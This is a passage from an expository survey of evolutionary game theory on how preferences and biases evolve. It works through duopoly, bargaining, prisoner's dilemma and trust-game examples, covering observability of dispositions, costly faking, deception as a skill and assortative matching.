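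A simple sale shows why toughness can be an advantage and why it stays moderate. A buyer values a painting at 120 and makes one offer. The seller's own value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120, and only she knows it. If she is a payoff maximizer, she accepts any offer above that value. The buyer's best offer is then 60, which she accepts half the time, and her average gain is 15, counting refusals as zero.

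Now suppose that she insists on at least 40 more than the painting is worth to her, and that the buyer knows this. His best offer rises to 80. She accepts only when the painting is worth less than 40 to her, which happens a third of the time. She gains 60 on average when she sells, so her overall average is 20. If the buyer hadn't known and had still offered 60, she would have averaged only about 8. Insisting on the extra 40 makes her refuse profitable sales, and only the higher offer makes up for that loss.

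The seller does best by demanding an extra 40. If she demands an extra 80, the buyer offers 100, but she sells only one time in six and her average gain falls back to 15. Any extra demand hurts the buyer, whose average gain drops from 30 with a maximizing seller to about 13 with one who demands an extra 40. Together, the buyer and that seller gain over a quarter less than they would if she were a maximizer.

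Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that tough behaviour can survive in a two-stage game of competing demands even when it destroys almost all of the surplus. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) applies the idea to international relations, where being "irrationally" tough brings better bargains but also more conflict.

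But an obstinate bargainer need not be greedy. Tore Ellingsen showed in 1997 that when flexible and obstinate players make demands on a shared sum, the only stable mix contains flexible players and obstinate ones who insist on exactly half.

### Liking what one owns

People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, a pattern known as the endowment effect. When Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class, the owners' asking prices were about twice what the others would pay. Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler offer an evolutionary explanation based on barter in *Learning to Like What You Have* (2003).

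In their model, one group of people owns meat, say, and another owns grain. Each person has one unit, and a balanced diet gives higher fitness. Pairs trade according to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. A person with an endowment effect gets extra satisfaction, e, from each unit of his own good that he keeps. This makes having no deal less bad for him, so the other side has to offer better terms. But he also eats too much of his own good.

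For example, suppose a person's fitness is the square root of the meat they eat plus the square root of the grain. Two maximizers swap half a unit each, and both reach 1.414. If the meat owner has e = 0.2 and the grain owner has no bias, the meat owner gives up 0.40 of his meat for 0.47 of the other's grain. His fitness rises to 1.461 and his partner's falls to 1.359. If both have e = 0.2, each gives up about 0.365, and both end up at 1.401. They trade too little, but if only one of them lost the bias, that person's fitness would fall to 1.359.

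Huck and colleagues prove in general that, whatever the partner's type, a small positive endowment effect (e > 0) does better than none, and none does better than any negative e. Under payoff-monotonic selection, people who undervalue what they own (e < 0) therefore die out, and some endowment effect survives. Huck and colleagues could not show in general that the population settles on a single value of e.

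Their explanation also depends on what players can fall back on without a deal. In some models of bargaining by alternating offers, an alternative available elsewhere affects the terms only if it is better than the deal on the table. Huck and colleagues argue that goods already in hand are different, because their owner can live on them while the haggling continues. Anthropologists' reports of hard face-to-face bargaining between tribes make this setting plausible, but they can't establish that it produced the bias. The strongest point in favour of an inherited preference is that people in experimental markets also overvalue the mugs they own, even though this doesn't get them a better price.

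### Ignoring some differences

*The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) examines when people benefit from coarse preferences, which means treating a range of payoffs as equal. For example, a car buyer might decide that $20,000 and $22,000 are equally unacceptable and that $16,000 is fine.

The first example is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob earn 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 11 and the other gets nothing. Payoff maximizers defect. But suppose Alice and Bob both regard any payoff of 10 or more as good enough. Then neither has a reason to defect for 11, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If Alice came to prefer 11 to 10, she would want to defect. Bob, knowing this, would no longer expect a good enough payoff from cooperating, so he would defect too, leaving Alice with 1 instead of the 10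 she earns when she doesn't care about the extra point.

Halpern and colleagues extend this to games in which more of one player's action always helps the other, or always hurts. If both players have coarse preferences and neither plays a material best reply, each treats the other better than a payoff maximizer would. Bob is content as long as his payoff stays within an acceptable range. If Alice pushes his payoff out of that range, he moves towards his material best reply. That move must hurt Alice, or she would provoke it on purpose. Bob's original action must therefore have been better for her than his best reply. The argument holds whether the players' actions are substitutes or complements.

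If only one player has coarse preferences and actions are substitutes, the result reverses, and that player treats the other worse than a maximizer would. Coarse preferences can therefore act as a promise when both players have them and as a threat when only one does, whereas an altruist is biased toward helping the other player in every game, and a spiteful player toward harming them.

Coarse preferences don't help in a zero-sum game, where the players' interests are completely opposed. Bob would lose whatever Alice gained from her commitment, so he does better to play as if she had never made it, and she gets the same payoff as if both players were maximizers.

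## Does the advantage last once every possible disposition can compete?

The models described so far let only a few dispositions compete, and the result depends on which ones. For example, duopolists who differ only in how far they overestimate demand end up overestimating it by 24 and producing 48 units each. In the same market, duopolists who differ only in the weight they put on the rival's profit end up producing 45 each, because the formula −b / (2 + b) from the previous section gives a stable weight of −1/3.

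Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, model a large population whose members meet at random and play a symmetric game with finitely many actions. Newcomers may have any utility function over the game's outcomes. When players can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. An outcome is efficient here if no other strategy would earn more when both players use it. Neither spiteful duopolists nor mutually optimistic ones reach an efficient outcome.

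### The secret handshake

The argument behind the theorem comes from *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990). Suppose everyone follows a convention that earns them 2 each, although another would earn them 3, and two people who follow different conventions earn nothing. A lone newcomer who follows the better convention then earns nothing. Robson therefore gave his newcomers a costless signal, the "secret handshake". They follow the better convention with anyone who returns the signal and the old one with everyone else. If they make up a share s of the population, they average 2(1 − s) + 3s = 2 + s, which is more than the 2 everyone else earns, however small s is.

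In Dekel and colleagues' model, a newcomer's visible preferences already identify it, so it needs no separate signal. The newcomer can have any preferences, and complete indifference between all outcomes is enough for the argument. An indifferent player is willing to act like an incumbent when it meets one, and to act efficiently when it meets its own kind. The incumbent can see that it is facing a newcomer, but it cares only about outcomes, so its usual action is still a best response as long as the newcomer acts like an incumbent.

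An indifferent player is just as willing to do anything else. Dekel and colleagues call an outcome stable only if the incumbents do at least as well as the newcomers in every equilibrium close to the old behaviour, so a single such equilibrium that favours the newcomers makes the outcome unstable. The theorem identifies outcomes that the right newcomers could overturn, but it doesn't establish whether those newcomers would reach the equilibrium that favours them.

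### Invading the optimists

Two optimists who overestimate demand by 24 earn 1,152 each, but would earn 1,800 each if both produced 30. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this duopoly, because output can take any value. It would apply if firms could produce only whole units up to some capacity, which suggests the optimists are open to invasion. We can check this by constructing an invader.

No newcomer can do better against an optimist than optimists do against each other. An optimist answers an output of q with 72 − q/2, which leaves the newcomer with a profit of q(48 − q/2). This profit peaks at 1,152 when q = 48, which is what optimists produce and earn against each other. Newcomers can therefore do better than optimists only through what they earn from one another.

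A "matcher" is a firm that wants only to produce the same amount as its rival. Against an optimist, it produces 48, the only solution to q = 72 − q/2, and both firms earn 1,152. When two matchers meet, any common output is an equilibrium. If they settle on 30, they earn 1,800 each. If matchers make up a share s of the population, they then average 1,152 + 648s, while optimists still average 1,152. Once matchers have taken over, they are also hard to exploit, because a newcomer that produces q faces a rival that also produces q. The newcomer therefore earns q(120 − 2q), which is never more than 1,800.

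This invasion might not happen, for several reasons. If managers differ only in how optimistically they judge demand, none will want to match a rival's output, so no matchers will appear. Matchers must also settle on a good output. They do better than the optimists anywhere between 12 and 48 units, but worse above 48. Heifetz and colleagues' model excludes matchers because it allows only one equilibrium for each pair of types. Finally, the matchers' advantage is tiny at first. If one firm in a thousand is a matcher, matchers earn about 0.65 more than optimists on a profit of 1,152, and bad luck could easily wipe out the matchers.

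### Games with no stable outcome

An efficient outcome may be stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, players who prefer to match the other player's action can cooperate with one another and still defect against a defector. But efficiency doesn't guarantee stability, and some games have no stable outcome.

Suppose two people want to go through a narrow door. If one leads and the other follows, the leader gets 8 and the follower 2. If both try to lead or both try to follow, they get nothing. Two people who use the same strategy do best if each tosses a coin to decide whether to lead. This gives them 2.5 on average, and only this efficient outcome could be stable. People willing to toss a coin must be indifferent between leading and following when the other person also tosses one. Suppose a newcomer is indifferent between all outcomes and tosses a coin too. In one equilibrium, the incumbents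 keep tossing coins among themselves but always follow when they meet him, since they do equally well either way. He leads half the time and averages 4, more than the 2.5 they get with each other, so the efficient outcome isn't stable either.

Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extended the efficiency result to games between separate groups, such as buyers and sellers. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. With two groups, a Pareto-efficient outcome is stable if each side would lose by changing only its own action. Stability is harder to achieve with three or more groups, because newcomers can enter several groups at once and offset their losses in some matches with gains in others.

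### Hostility to strangers

The handshake works because incumbents' preferences don't depend on whom they are dealing with. In *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, Herold and Kuzmics (2009) let preferences depend on the other player's type but kept almost everything else in Dekel and colleagues' model, and this change reversed the conclusion.

Suppose the optimists in the duopoly behave as before with one another but flood the market with 120 units when they meet any other type. This threat doesn't reduce their profits as long as they meet only each other. A matcher can't earn anything against them, and its best reply is to produce nothing. If matchers make up a share s of the population, they average at most 1,800s, while the optimists average 1,152(1 − s). The optimists stay ahead until matchers make up about 39 percent of the population, so a small group of matchers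 can't invade, even though everyone would be better off if matchers took over.

Herold and Kuzmics proved a general result of this kind for finite games. If both players use the same strategy and each earns more than they could guarantee themselves whatever the other did, some discriminating type makes that outcome stable. Players of this type use the required strategy with each other and try to minimize everyone else's payoff. In the duopoly, the guaranteed minimum is zero, because a rival can always flood the market. A population that earned less than the minimum could be invaded by maximizers, who always get at least that much. The stability test is stricter than that of Dekel and colleagues, because members of the population must earn strictly more than any small group of newcomers in every equilibrium.

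Types that don't discriminate are vulnerable in a less obvious way. Suppose a population of cooperators is playing a prisoner's dilemma, and a new type appears that treats everyone present as the cooperators do but would cooperate with some third type, not yet present, even if that type defected. The new type earns exactly what the cooperators earn, so selection doesn't stop it from spreading by chance. If it becomes common and the third type then arrives, the newcomers can defect against it and earn more than they would from mutual cooperation. The same could happen to the matchers, because a firm whose rival produced nothing could produce 60 units and earn 3,600. Herold and Kuzmics show that this kind of drift is possible in any game where the highest payoff a player could get exceeds the efficient one. Coordination games are an exception.

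When types are visible and preferences are unrestricted, the theory predicts very little about behaviour. Either overconfident or restrained duopolists could last, provided that each kind recognizes and punishes outsiders. Programs that read each other's code can support a similarly wide range of outcomes. Herold and Kuzmics suggest that separate societies might play the same game in very different ways.

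### Choosing partners

Firms can rarely choose their competitors, but people choose their spouses, co-authors and business partners. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, assume that matches last only if no two people would both rather leave their partners and pair up with each other. In their model, partners can also agree to toss a coin to decide who takes which role.

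In one game, partners who both insist on their own way earn 3 each. If only one gives way, that one earns 2 and the other earns 8. Selfish players always insist, so they earn 3 each when paired together. People who care only about the pair's total can reach 10 together, but they don't mind who gets the larger share, so someone greedier may pair with them and regularly take the 8.

Wang and Wu describe two types that avoid both problems. "Morally constrained selfish" people want the highest total first, and then as much of it as they can get. If one of them keeps ending up with 2, she can find another of her kind, agree to toss a coin for the roles, and average 5. "Parochial efficient" people value only partnerships with their own type, and within those they want the highest total. They also average 5, because any sacrifice one of them makes benefits another. When types are visible, each type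 does at least as well as any competitor in every finite symmetric game, whatever its share of the population.

If types are hidden, the morally constrained can fall behind in many games. A morally constrained person who leaves a bad match may next meet someone of another type who will spoil the agreement. A parochial person risks less by leaving, because if his current partner is an outsider, he gets nothing from her and can't do worse with someone else. Wang and Wu show that parochial efficient types still do at least as well as any competitor. Their result assumes that rematching is free and that people can approach one another with proposals, so it may not carry over to a market where finding a new partner takes months.

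### The cost of being complicated

All of these dispositions require some thought. A matcher must work out what its rival will do, and someone with a secret handshake must behave differently with different people. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk studied what happens when thinking itself reduces an agent's payoff. They also dropped the assumption that everyone responds optimally to everyone else, so some of their agents always do the same thing, whomever they meet.

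Their main example includes our duopoly as a special case. A firm that always produces 40 won't cut its output in response to a spiteful or optimistic rival. In a population of such firms, any firm does best by also producing 40, which earns it 1,600. A maximizer would do this too, so without costs the population couldn't drive it out, and it could spread by chance. Spiteful firms that produce 45 each couldn't drive out a firm that always produces 45 either, since it would earn the same 1,350 as they do.

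If working out a best response costs a little, a maximizer among firms that always produce 40 earns 1,600 minus this cost, so it dies out. The spiteful firms lose to rivals that produce 45 without calculating. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, with any such cost, however small, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the ordinary equilibrium action every time, so the firms behave like maximizers without working out a best response.

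They extend this argument to the secret handshake, which they take to be even more costly than ordinary reasoning. But complexity costs keep out newcomers only when they are rare. Matchers who enter a population that always produces 40 earn 1,600 when they meet an incumbent and 1,800 when they meet each other. If matchers make up a share s of the population and matching costs c per meeting, they average 1,600 + 200s − c, which exceeds the incumbents' 1,600 once s is greater than c/200. At a cost of 2, they need only a little over 1 percent of the population, so a modest cluster could still succeed.

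Fixed habits carry a larger penalty when agents play many games, because each game needs its own habit, while a single attitude towards other people can serve in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated small populations of 10 agents who divided their time between two games. The agents' actions hardly affected each other in the first game, while in the second the effect ranged from strongly harmful to strongly helpful. When the penalty for each separate habit was large enough, agents with a general attitude took over. They were spiteful if actions in the second game were harmful enough and altruistic if those actions were helpful enough.

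This simulation can't show whether the condition holds in practice, because DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for a habit at about the lowest level that would make the general attitude win. In the runs just described, that penalty was 0.001, which is small compared with a typical payoff of about 0.25 but a hundred times the penalty for the ability to reason. They argue that learning a rule for every new situation may really be much more demanding than having a general ability, though they acknowledge that the ratio might look unrealistic.

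### Learning through a wrong model

Unlike the optimistic duopolist, which never learns from its mistake, the agents in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) learn from what they see, but their model of the world leaves out the truth.

Suppose a firm thinks each extra unit lowers the price by 0.5, when it really lowers it by 1. The firm has no fixed view about the strength of demand and estimates it from prices. Against a realist, it ends up producing 60 while the realist produces 30, so the margin is 30. The firm infers that the margin would be 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 75 if nobody produced anything. If demand really were like that, 60 would be its best response to 30, and the margin would be the 30 it observes. The firm therefore sees no evidence of its mistake, and it earns the leader's profit of 1,800.

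A firm with the false belief also adapts to the market. Suppose demand falls, so that the margin is now 60 − q₁ − q₂. Two realists would earn 400 each. A fixed overestimate of 30 was the best possible bias against a realist when demand was 120. An optimist with that bias now produces 40 and earns 400, so its advantage is gone. The firm that misjudges the effect of its output learns that demand is weaker, cuts back to 30, which is again the leader's quantity, and earns 450.

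He and Libgober give conditions under which only biased agents who learn can invade a population of realists. In one of their examples, two games occur equally often. Realists earn 0.3 in the first and 0.4 in the second, averaging 0.35. An agent who could commit to the best act in each game would earn 0.3 and 0.5. For any fixed belief, there is an equilibrium in which an agent with that belief averages at most 0.325, because an act that helps in one game does badly in the other.

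A learner can do better if it has what He and Libgober call an "illusion of control", the belief that its results depend only on its own act. It learns from its results which game it is in, then chooses the act with the best results for that game. Those results include how a realist opponent responds, so the learner picks what a leader would pick and averages 0.4. A realist correctly sees the opponent's act as separate, takes it as given, and ends up with less.

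Being more open-minded than a realist doesn't bring the same advantage. An agent that considers everything a realist does, plus some false possibilities, can reach the same correct conclusions and earn as much as the realist. To gain an advantage, it must rule out something true, and its opponents must be able to tell which group it belongs to.

Whether an error helps may depend on whether its holder learns. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, He and Libgober consider firms that receive private information about demand. Some of them overestimate how closely a rival's information resembles their own. When firms meet at random, this mistake raises the biased firms' profits if they have to infer from market data how strongly output affects price, but lowers their profits if they already know. Both results reverse if biased firms meet only one another.

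Learning can also make a disposition weak when it is rare and strong when it is common. He and Libgober show this with an investment game. Two people each invest 1 or 2 units, and each unit returns b times the pair's combined investment, plus noise. The second unit costs c. If b = 1 and c = 5.5, they earn 2 each when both invest 1 and 2.5 each when both invest 2. If only one invests 2, that person earns 0.5 and the other earns 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so realists invest 1.

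Now suppose a biased group wrongly believes that something always subtracts 6 from the return on each unit. To explain the returns they see, they must overestimate b. If they see a return of 3 on a total investment of 3, they conclude that b is (3 + 6) / 3 = 3. If they see a return of 4 on a total investment of 4, they conclude that b is (4 + 6) / 4 = 2.5.

| | Biased group is rare | Biased group is common |
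|---|---|---|
| Total investment in most of its matches | 3 | 4 |
| Its estimate of b | 3 | 2.5 |
| What its members invest against a realist | 2 | 1 |
| Its average payoff | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Realists' average payoff | 2 | 2 |

When members of the biased group are rare, they mostly meet realists, and their high estimate of b leads them to invest 2 against people who invest only 1. When they are common, they mostly meet one another and invest 2 each. Their estimate of b is then too low for investing 2 against a realist to look worthwhile, so realists can't take advantage of them. A few newcomers of either type would die out in a population of the other. With only one game to play, this kind of reversal can't happen between two types with fixed beliefs, because each type's payoff against a given opponent doesn't depend on how common the type is.

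## Must rivals see the disposition, and what stops others from faking it?

In the duopoly, the optimist earned more than a realist because its rival knew how much it would produce and cut back. Suppose instead that firms meet only once, choose their outputs at the same time, and know nothing about each other except what kinds of firm the population contains. A lone firm that overestimates demand by 30 expects its realist rival to produce 40, so it produces (150 − 40) / 2 = 55. The rival assumes it is facing another realist and produces 40. The margin is 25, and the optimist earns 1,375 instead of the 1,600 it would have earned as a realist. In general, a firm that overestimates demand by τ produces τ/2 too much and loses τ²/4.

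Realists can also invade a majority of optimists who can't recognize them. If every firm overestimates demand by 24, each produces 48 and earns 1,152. A realist they can recognize earns only 1,024, because they produce more against it. If they can't recognize it, they still produce 48, and the realist produces 36 and earns 1,296, more than the optimists earn against each other.

Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, proved a general version of this. When players meet at random and selection rewards the fitness their actions earn, the population's overall behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, whatever the players want. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that only efficient outcomes can be stable when preferences are visible, but that hidden preferences lead back to equilibrium play. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution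 of Individualistic Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about the preferences themselves, finding that a population of payoff maximizers is stable in a large set of environments with hidden preferences.

But equilibrium behaviour doesn't require maximizers. A firm that produces 40 out of superstition earns as much as a realist as long as demand stays the same.

### Dispositions that are visible some of the time

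Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Heifetz and colleagues assume that players recognize each other's types in a fixed share p of their meetings. In the rest, they know only the mix of types in the population. Suppose that every firm in the duopoly overestimates demand by τ. If one firm's overestimate rises by a unit, its profit rises by (120 − 5τ) / 9 in a meeting where its rival can see this, and falls by τ / 2 in a meeting where its rival can't. The population settles where these effects balance:

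p(120 − 5τ) / 9 = (1 − p)τ / 2,

which gives

τ = 240p / (9 + p).

This is the limit of their general formula as the two products become identical.

| Share of meetings in which types are visible | Surviving overestimate | As a share of demand | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 20% | 48 | 1,152 |
| 50% | 12.6 | 10.5% | 44.2 | 1,396 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 2.2% | 40.9 | 1,563 |
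| 0% | 0 | 0% | 40 | 1,600 |

Some bias survives whenever p is above zero. In a population of realists, a firm with a very small overestimate loses almost nothing in meetings where nobody sees it, but earns about 13 per unit in meetings where somebody does. If types are visible only a tenth of the time, though, the surviving firms produce just 2 percent more than realists would.

How much a signal reveals matters as well as how often players receive it. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals the other player's preferences can make a strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who alone changed their action would do worse) unstable, even if the signal is rare. *A note on evolution of preferences* (2017) adds that every strict equilibrium is stable if the signal is almost uninformative, no matter how often players receive it.

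The secret handshake illustrates the difference. In that example, the existing convention earned everyone 2, a better one would have earned them 3, and a mismatch earned nothing. If newcomers make up 1 percent of the population, and two who meet occasionally both know for certain that the other is a newcomer, they can switch to the better convention on those occasions at no risk. But if they have only a faint sign to go by, which 55 percent of newcomers and 45 percent of everyone else show, a newcomer who sees the sign should still put the chance that the other person is a newcomer at only 1.2 percent. If he switches, he will almost certainly earn nothing instead of 2.

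### Dispositions that pay without being visible

A rival doesn't need to know the optimist's beliefs if it can respond to the optimist's output over several rounds. An optimist that overestimates demand by 30 earns 1,375 in the first round, about 1,788 once its rival has cut back, and 1,689 after raising its own output again. By the third round, it has earned more in total than a realist would have. Optimism therefore helps in a lasting rivalry, but not in a single anonymous sale.

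A disposition can also survive because learning stops too early. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, point to a model by Gamba in which preferences that differ from material payoff can survive even though nobody can observe them. Her players' beliefs need to be correct only about what actually happens in the game. Suppose everyone in the ultimatum game believes that responders reject greedy offers. Nobody then makes a greedy offer, so nobody finds out whether the belief is true. A revengeful responder earns as much as an egoist, so selection favors neither.

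Another exception arises when people with a rare disposition meet each other more often than chance would suggest. This may happen because people often deal with relatives, neighbours, or others who learned from the same teachers. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ. The index is the probability that a person of a given type meets someone of that type, minus the probability that a person of the other type does, calculated when one of the types is very rare. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if each type meets only itself. For siblings who each copy one of their parents at random, it is 1/2.

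Suppose that σ is 0.2 in the duopoly, perhaps because many firms learned their habits from the same founder. A rare newcomer that produces x among firms that produce y then earns, on average,

0.8 × x(120 − x − y) + 0.2 × x(120 − 2x).

If the others are realists who produce 40, the newcomer does best by producing about 36.7, which earns it 1,613 while they earn 1,600. Restrained firms can therefore invade even though nobody recognizes them. The population is stable when the newcomer's best output is the same as everyone else's, which happens at 37.5. Each firm then earns 1,687.5.

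The same expression describes what a partly moral person might want. Alger and Weibull define *homo moralis* as someone who puts a weight of 1 − κ on their own payoff and a weight of κ on the payoff they would get if the other person acted as they do. They prove that the stable degree of morality, κ, equals σ. Someone with these preferences already does what would be best for a rare newcomer, so a newcomer who acts differently does worse. The proof requires that only one such act be best.

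In one example, two cooperators earn 5 each and two defectors earn 3 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 2. People with a κ of 1/4 or less always defect, and those with a κ of 2/3 or more always cooperate. At 1/2, the value for siblings, they cooperate two thirds of the time.

A restrained firm earns more because it meets other restrained firms more often, not because rivals react to it or because it acts more boldly. Assortative matching therefore supports restraint in the duopoly, but not optimism or spite.

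In a small population the effect is reversed, because a lone newcomer never meets its own type, while its competitors do meet it. Overproducing reduces the newcomer's profit slightly, but it also reduces its competitors' profits, and selection compares the two. In the duopoly, the stable output is 120 / (3 + σ), and in a population of N firms that meet in random pairs, σ is in effect −1 / (N − 1). With 100 firms, each produces 40.1, almost the same as a realist's output. With ten firms, each produces 41.5. With two, each produces 60 and neither makes any profit.

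Finally, two errors may cancel out. A firm that overestimates both demand and its unit cost by 10 produces 40, as a realist would. If it corrected only one error, it would produce 35 or 45 and earn 1,575 instead of 1,600. Heller and Mohlin cite work by Frenkel, Heller and Teper in which several hidden biases survive because they roughly offset one another. That result requires a selection process that isn't strictly payoff-monotonic.

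### Why not just pretend?

If a disposition has to be visible, people without it have a reason to imitate its outward signs. In the trust game, a Bob who only appeared to have a conscience would earn 1 from Ann, while an honest Bob earns 0.6. If enough people could do this, Ann would ignore how Bob looks, and an honest Bob would lose his advantage.

Frank argued that some signs of emotion are hard to fake. As Heifetz and colleagues describe his argument, a blush after a lie may result from automatic physical reactions that people can't easily control. Someone who could control them could lie without being caught. But the same reactions may help people respond quickly to predators and enemies, so the skilled liar would react more slowly to danger.

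In a 2011 survey that Heller and Mohlin quote, Robson and Samuelson thought this kind of answer incomplete. Evolution also produced the signals and linked them to the emotions behind them, and there are many mimics among animals and people. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", they wrote. They wanted models in which preferences, signals and reactions to signals all evolve together.

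Even without deliberate mimicry, an unreliable signal may not be enough for honesty to spread from small beginnings. The economist Joseph Harrington raised this problem in a 1989 comment on Frank's article. Suppose that 80 percent of Bobs with a conscience look honest, but so do 20 percent of those without one. Ann can keep 0.5 by not trusting anyone, so she trusts Bob only if he is more likely than not to be honest. Three cases follow:

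- If fewer than 20 percent of Bobs have a conscience, most of those who look honest are cheats. Ann trusts nobody, everyone in Bob's position earns nothing, and a conscience brings no advantage.
- If between 20 and 80 percent have one, Ann trusts the Bobs who look honest. A Bob with a conscience averages 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and a cheat averages 0.2, so honesty spreads.
- If more than 80 percent have one, Ann does best to trust everybody. Cheats then earn 1 and honest Bobs 0.6, so cheating spreads.

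The population can therefore settle with 80 percent of Bobs honest, but it can also remain almost entirely dishonest unless the honest share passes 20 percent, by luck or for some other reason. The result changes if some honest people have a look that no cheat can produce. Ann can trust that look however rare it is, so honesty has an advantage from the start.

Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) describes another way honesty could have begun. Guilt may first have helped people resist the temptation to cheat in repeated dealings, where cheating brings a quick gain but a larger loss later. Guilt could then have become common before anyone learned to recognize its signs. This is plausible, but it assumes that people already had long-term relationships in which honesty benefited them.

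### When faking is possible but costly

Heifetz and colleagues also built a model in which signals and dispositions evolve together. In the duopoly, each firm overestimates demand by τ but appears to overestimate it by m. Exaggerating its bias reduces the firm's fitness by c(m − τ)², where c measures how hard the bias is to fake. Rivals see only m, but they know how m and τ are related in the population.

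Consider firms that all display the same m. Rivals treat them alike, so a firm with a larger τ gets no better treatment than the others. It loses τ²/4 by producing too much, just as the unrecognized optimist did, but it saves on the cost of exaggerating. The total loss, τ²/4 + c(m − τ)², is smallest when

τ = 4cm / (1 + 4c).

If c = 1, the most successful firms have a true bias equal to 80 percent of the one they display. Rivals come to expect this and discount the display accordingly. The display itself also evolves, and with identical products the population ends up at

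τ = 960c / (9 + 40c) and m = 240(1 + 4c) / (9 + 40c).

| Cost of faking, c | True overestimate | Displayed overestimate | Profit of each firm, after the cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faking is impossible | 24 | 24 | 1,152 |
| 1 | 19.6 | 24.5 | 1,230 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 25.8 | 1,455 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 26.6 | 1,580 |

At c = 1, the true bias is about 16 percent of demand and the displayed bias about 20 percent. The exaggeration doesn't fool anyone, but a firm that stopped exaggerating would be worse off. If it displayed its true bias, which is 19.6 in absolute terms, rivals would assume the real figure was 15.7 and produce more.

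As faking becomes cheaper, firms display slightly more optimism but are actually much less optimistic. If faking costs nothing, rivals ignore the display and the true bias disappears. The firms earn more when faking is cheap, because each produces less. In a game where the visible disposition was a conscience, easy faking would instead eliminate a trait that helps both sides.

In the model, the answer depends on c, which is hard to estimate. It might be low for a negotiator who only has to keep a straight face for an hour. It would be higher for one who has to turn down good deals for years to maintain a reputation for toughness, and perhaps higher still for a computer program whose code others can read. Someone who believes his own exaggeration isn't faking in this sense. Instead of c, he bears the losses from acting on the false belief.

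### Deception as a skill

Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each person has preferences and a level of cognitive skill, and a higher level subtracts more from their fitness. When two people of different levels meet, the more skilled one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other person's preferences and can make them believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If deception fails, or if both have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

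Whether deception on this scale ruins cooperation depends on two numbers. The first is the most a person could gain by departing from the efficient act while the other person sticks to it. The second is the effective cost of deception, which is the smallest ratio, across skill levels, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. In games where players can punish one another, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain is no larger than the effective cost.

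In the prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob, each earned 10 when both cooperated, and either could earn 11 by defecting alone, a gain of 1. Suppose there is only one higher level of skill, and it costs 0.3. If deception works half the time, the effective cost is 0.6, which is less than the gain. A rare deceiver among cooperators then averages 10 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 10.2, so deceivers can invade. If deception works only a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 1.2, which exceeds the gain. A deceiver then averages 9.95, so cooperation survives.

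In the duopoly, the efficient output is 30 per firm. A firm that deceived its partner into producing 30 could produce 45 and earn 2,025 instead of 1,800. By the same rule, restraint would survive only if each successful deception cost the deceiver at least 225, an eighth of the profit each firm earns when both produce 30. If an efficient outcome is already an equilibrium, no such cost is necessary, because nobody can gain by departing from it.

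When cooperation is stable, everyone has the lowest level of skill, because no one can gain by deceiving others and there are no deceivers to guard against. If the gain from departing is larger than the effective cost, most games have no stable outcome. Heller and Mohlin suggest that the population might then cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when people of different skill levels coexist and behave inefficiently.

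Skill at deception can also be wasted. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that level 2 costs 1, always deceives level 1, and makes up 90 percent of the population. People at level 2 win 1 against the naive tenth, draw on average with each other, and bear the cost of 1. People at level 1 lose 1 in nine out of ten meetings. Both groups average −0.9, whereas everyone would average zero if nobody had the skill. Heller and Mohlin show that such a population can be stable if level 3 costs more than 2.

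This result about cooperation has a serious weakness because it assumes that people see each other's preferences perfectly whenever deception fails. If they see them with a probability below 1, even one very close to 1, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can't be stable, even if deception carries an extremely large penalty.

The preferences that protect cooperation help explain why. Someone who defected only one time in a hundred would gain a little from a tolerant partner, so cooperators must be ready to punish even the slightest chance of defection. This works if they can always tell whom they are facing. If they sometimes can't, then once a few defectors arrive, any unidentified stranger might defect, and cooperators would then punish one another. Imperfect observation therefore harms cooperation more than it harms optimism in the duopoly, where the surviving bias only shrinks.

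### Paying to find out

Heller and Mohlin treat deceiving others and seeing through them as a single ability. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, focus on the person deciding whether to trust. In their model, one side's trustworthiness evolves along with the other side's ability to detect it.

Suppose Ann can pay 0.1 to learn for certain whether Bob has a conscience. If the share of honest Bobs, h, is above one half, an Ann who doesn't check trusts everyone and averages h. An Ann who checks keeps her 0.5 when she meets a cheat, so she averages h + 0.5(1 − h) − 0.1, which is more than h only if h is below 0.8. Honest Bobs always earn 0.6, while cheats earn 1 from every Ann who doesn't check and nothing from those who do. Honest Bobs therefore earn more than cheats only if more than 40 percent of Anns check.

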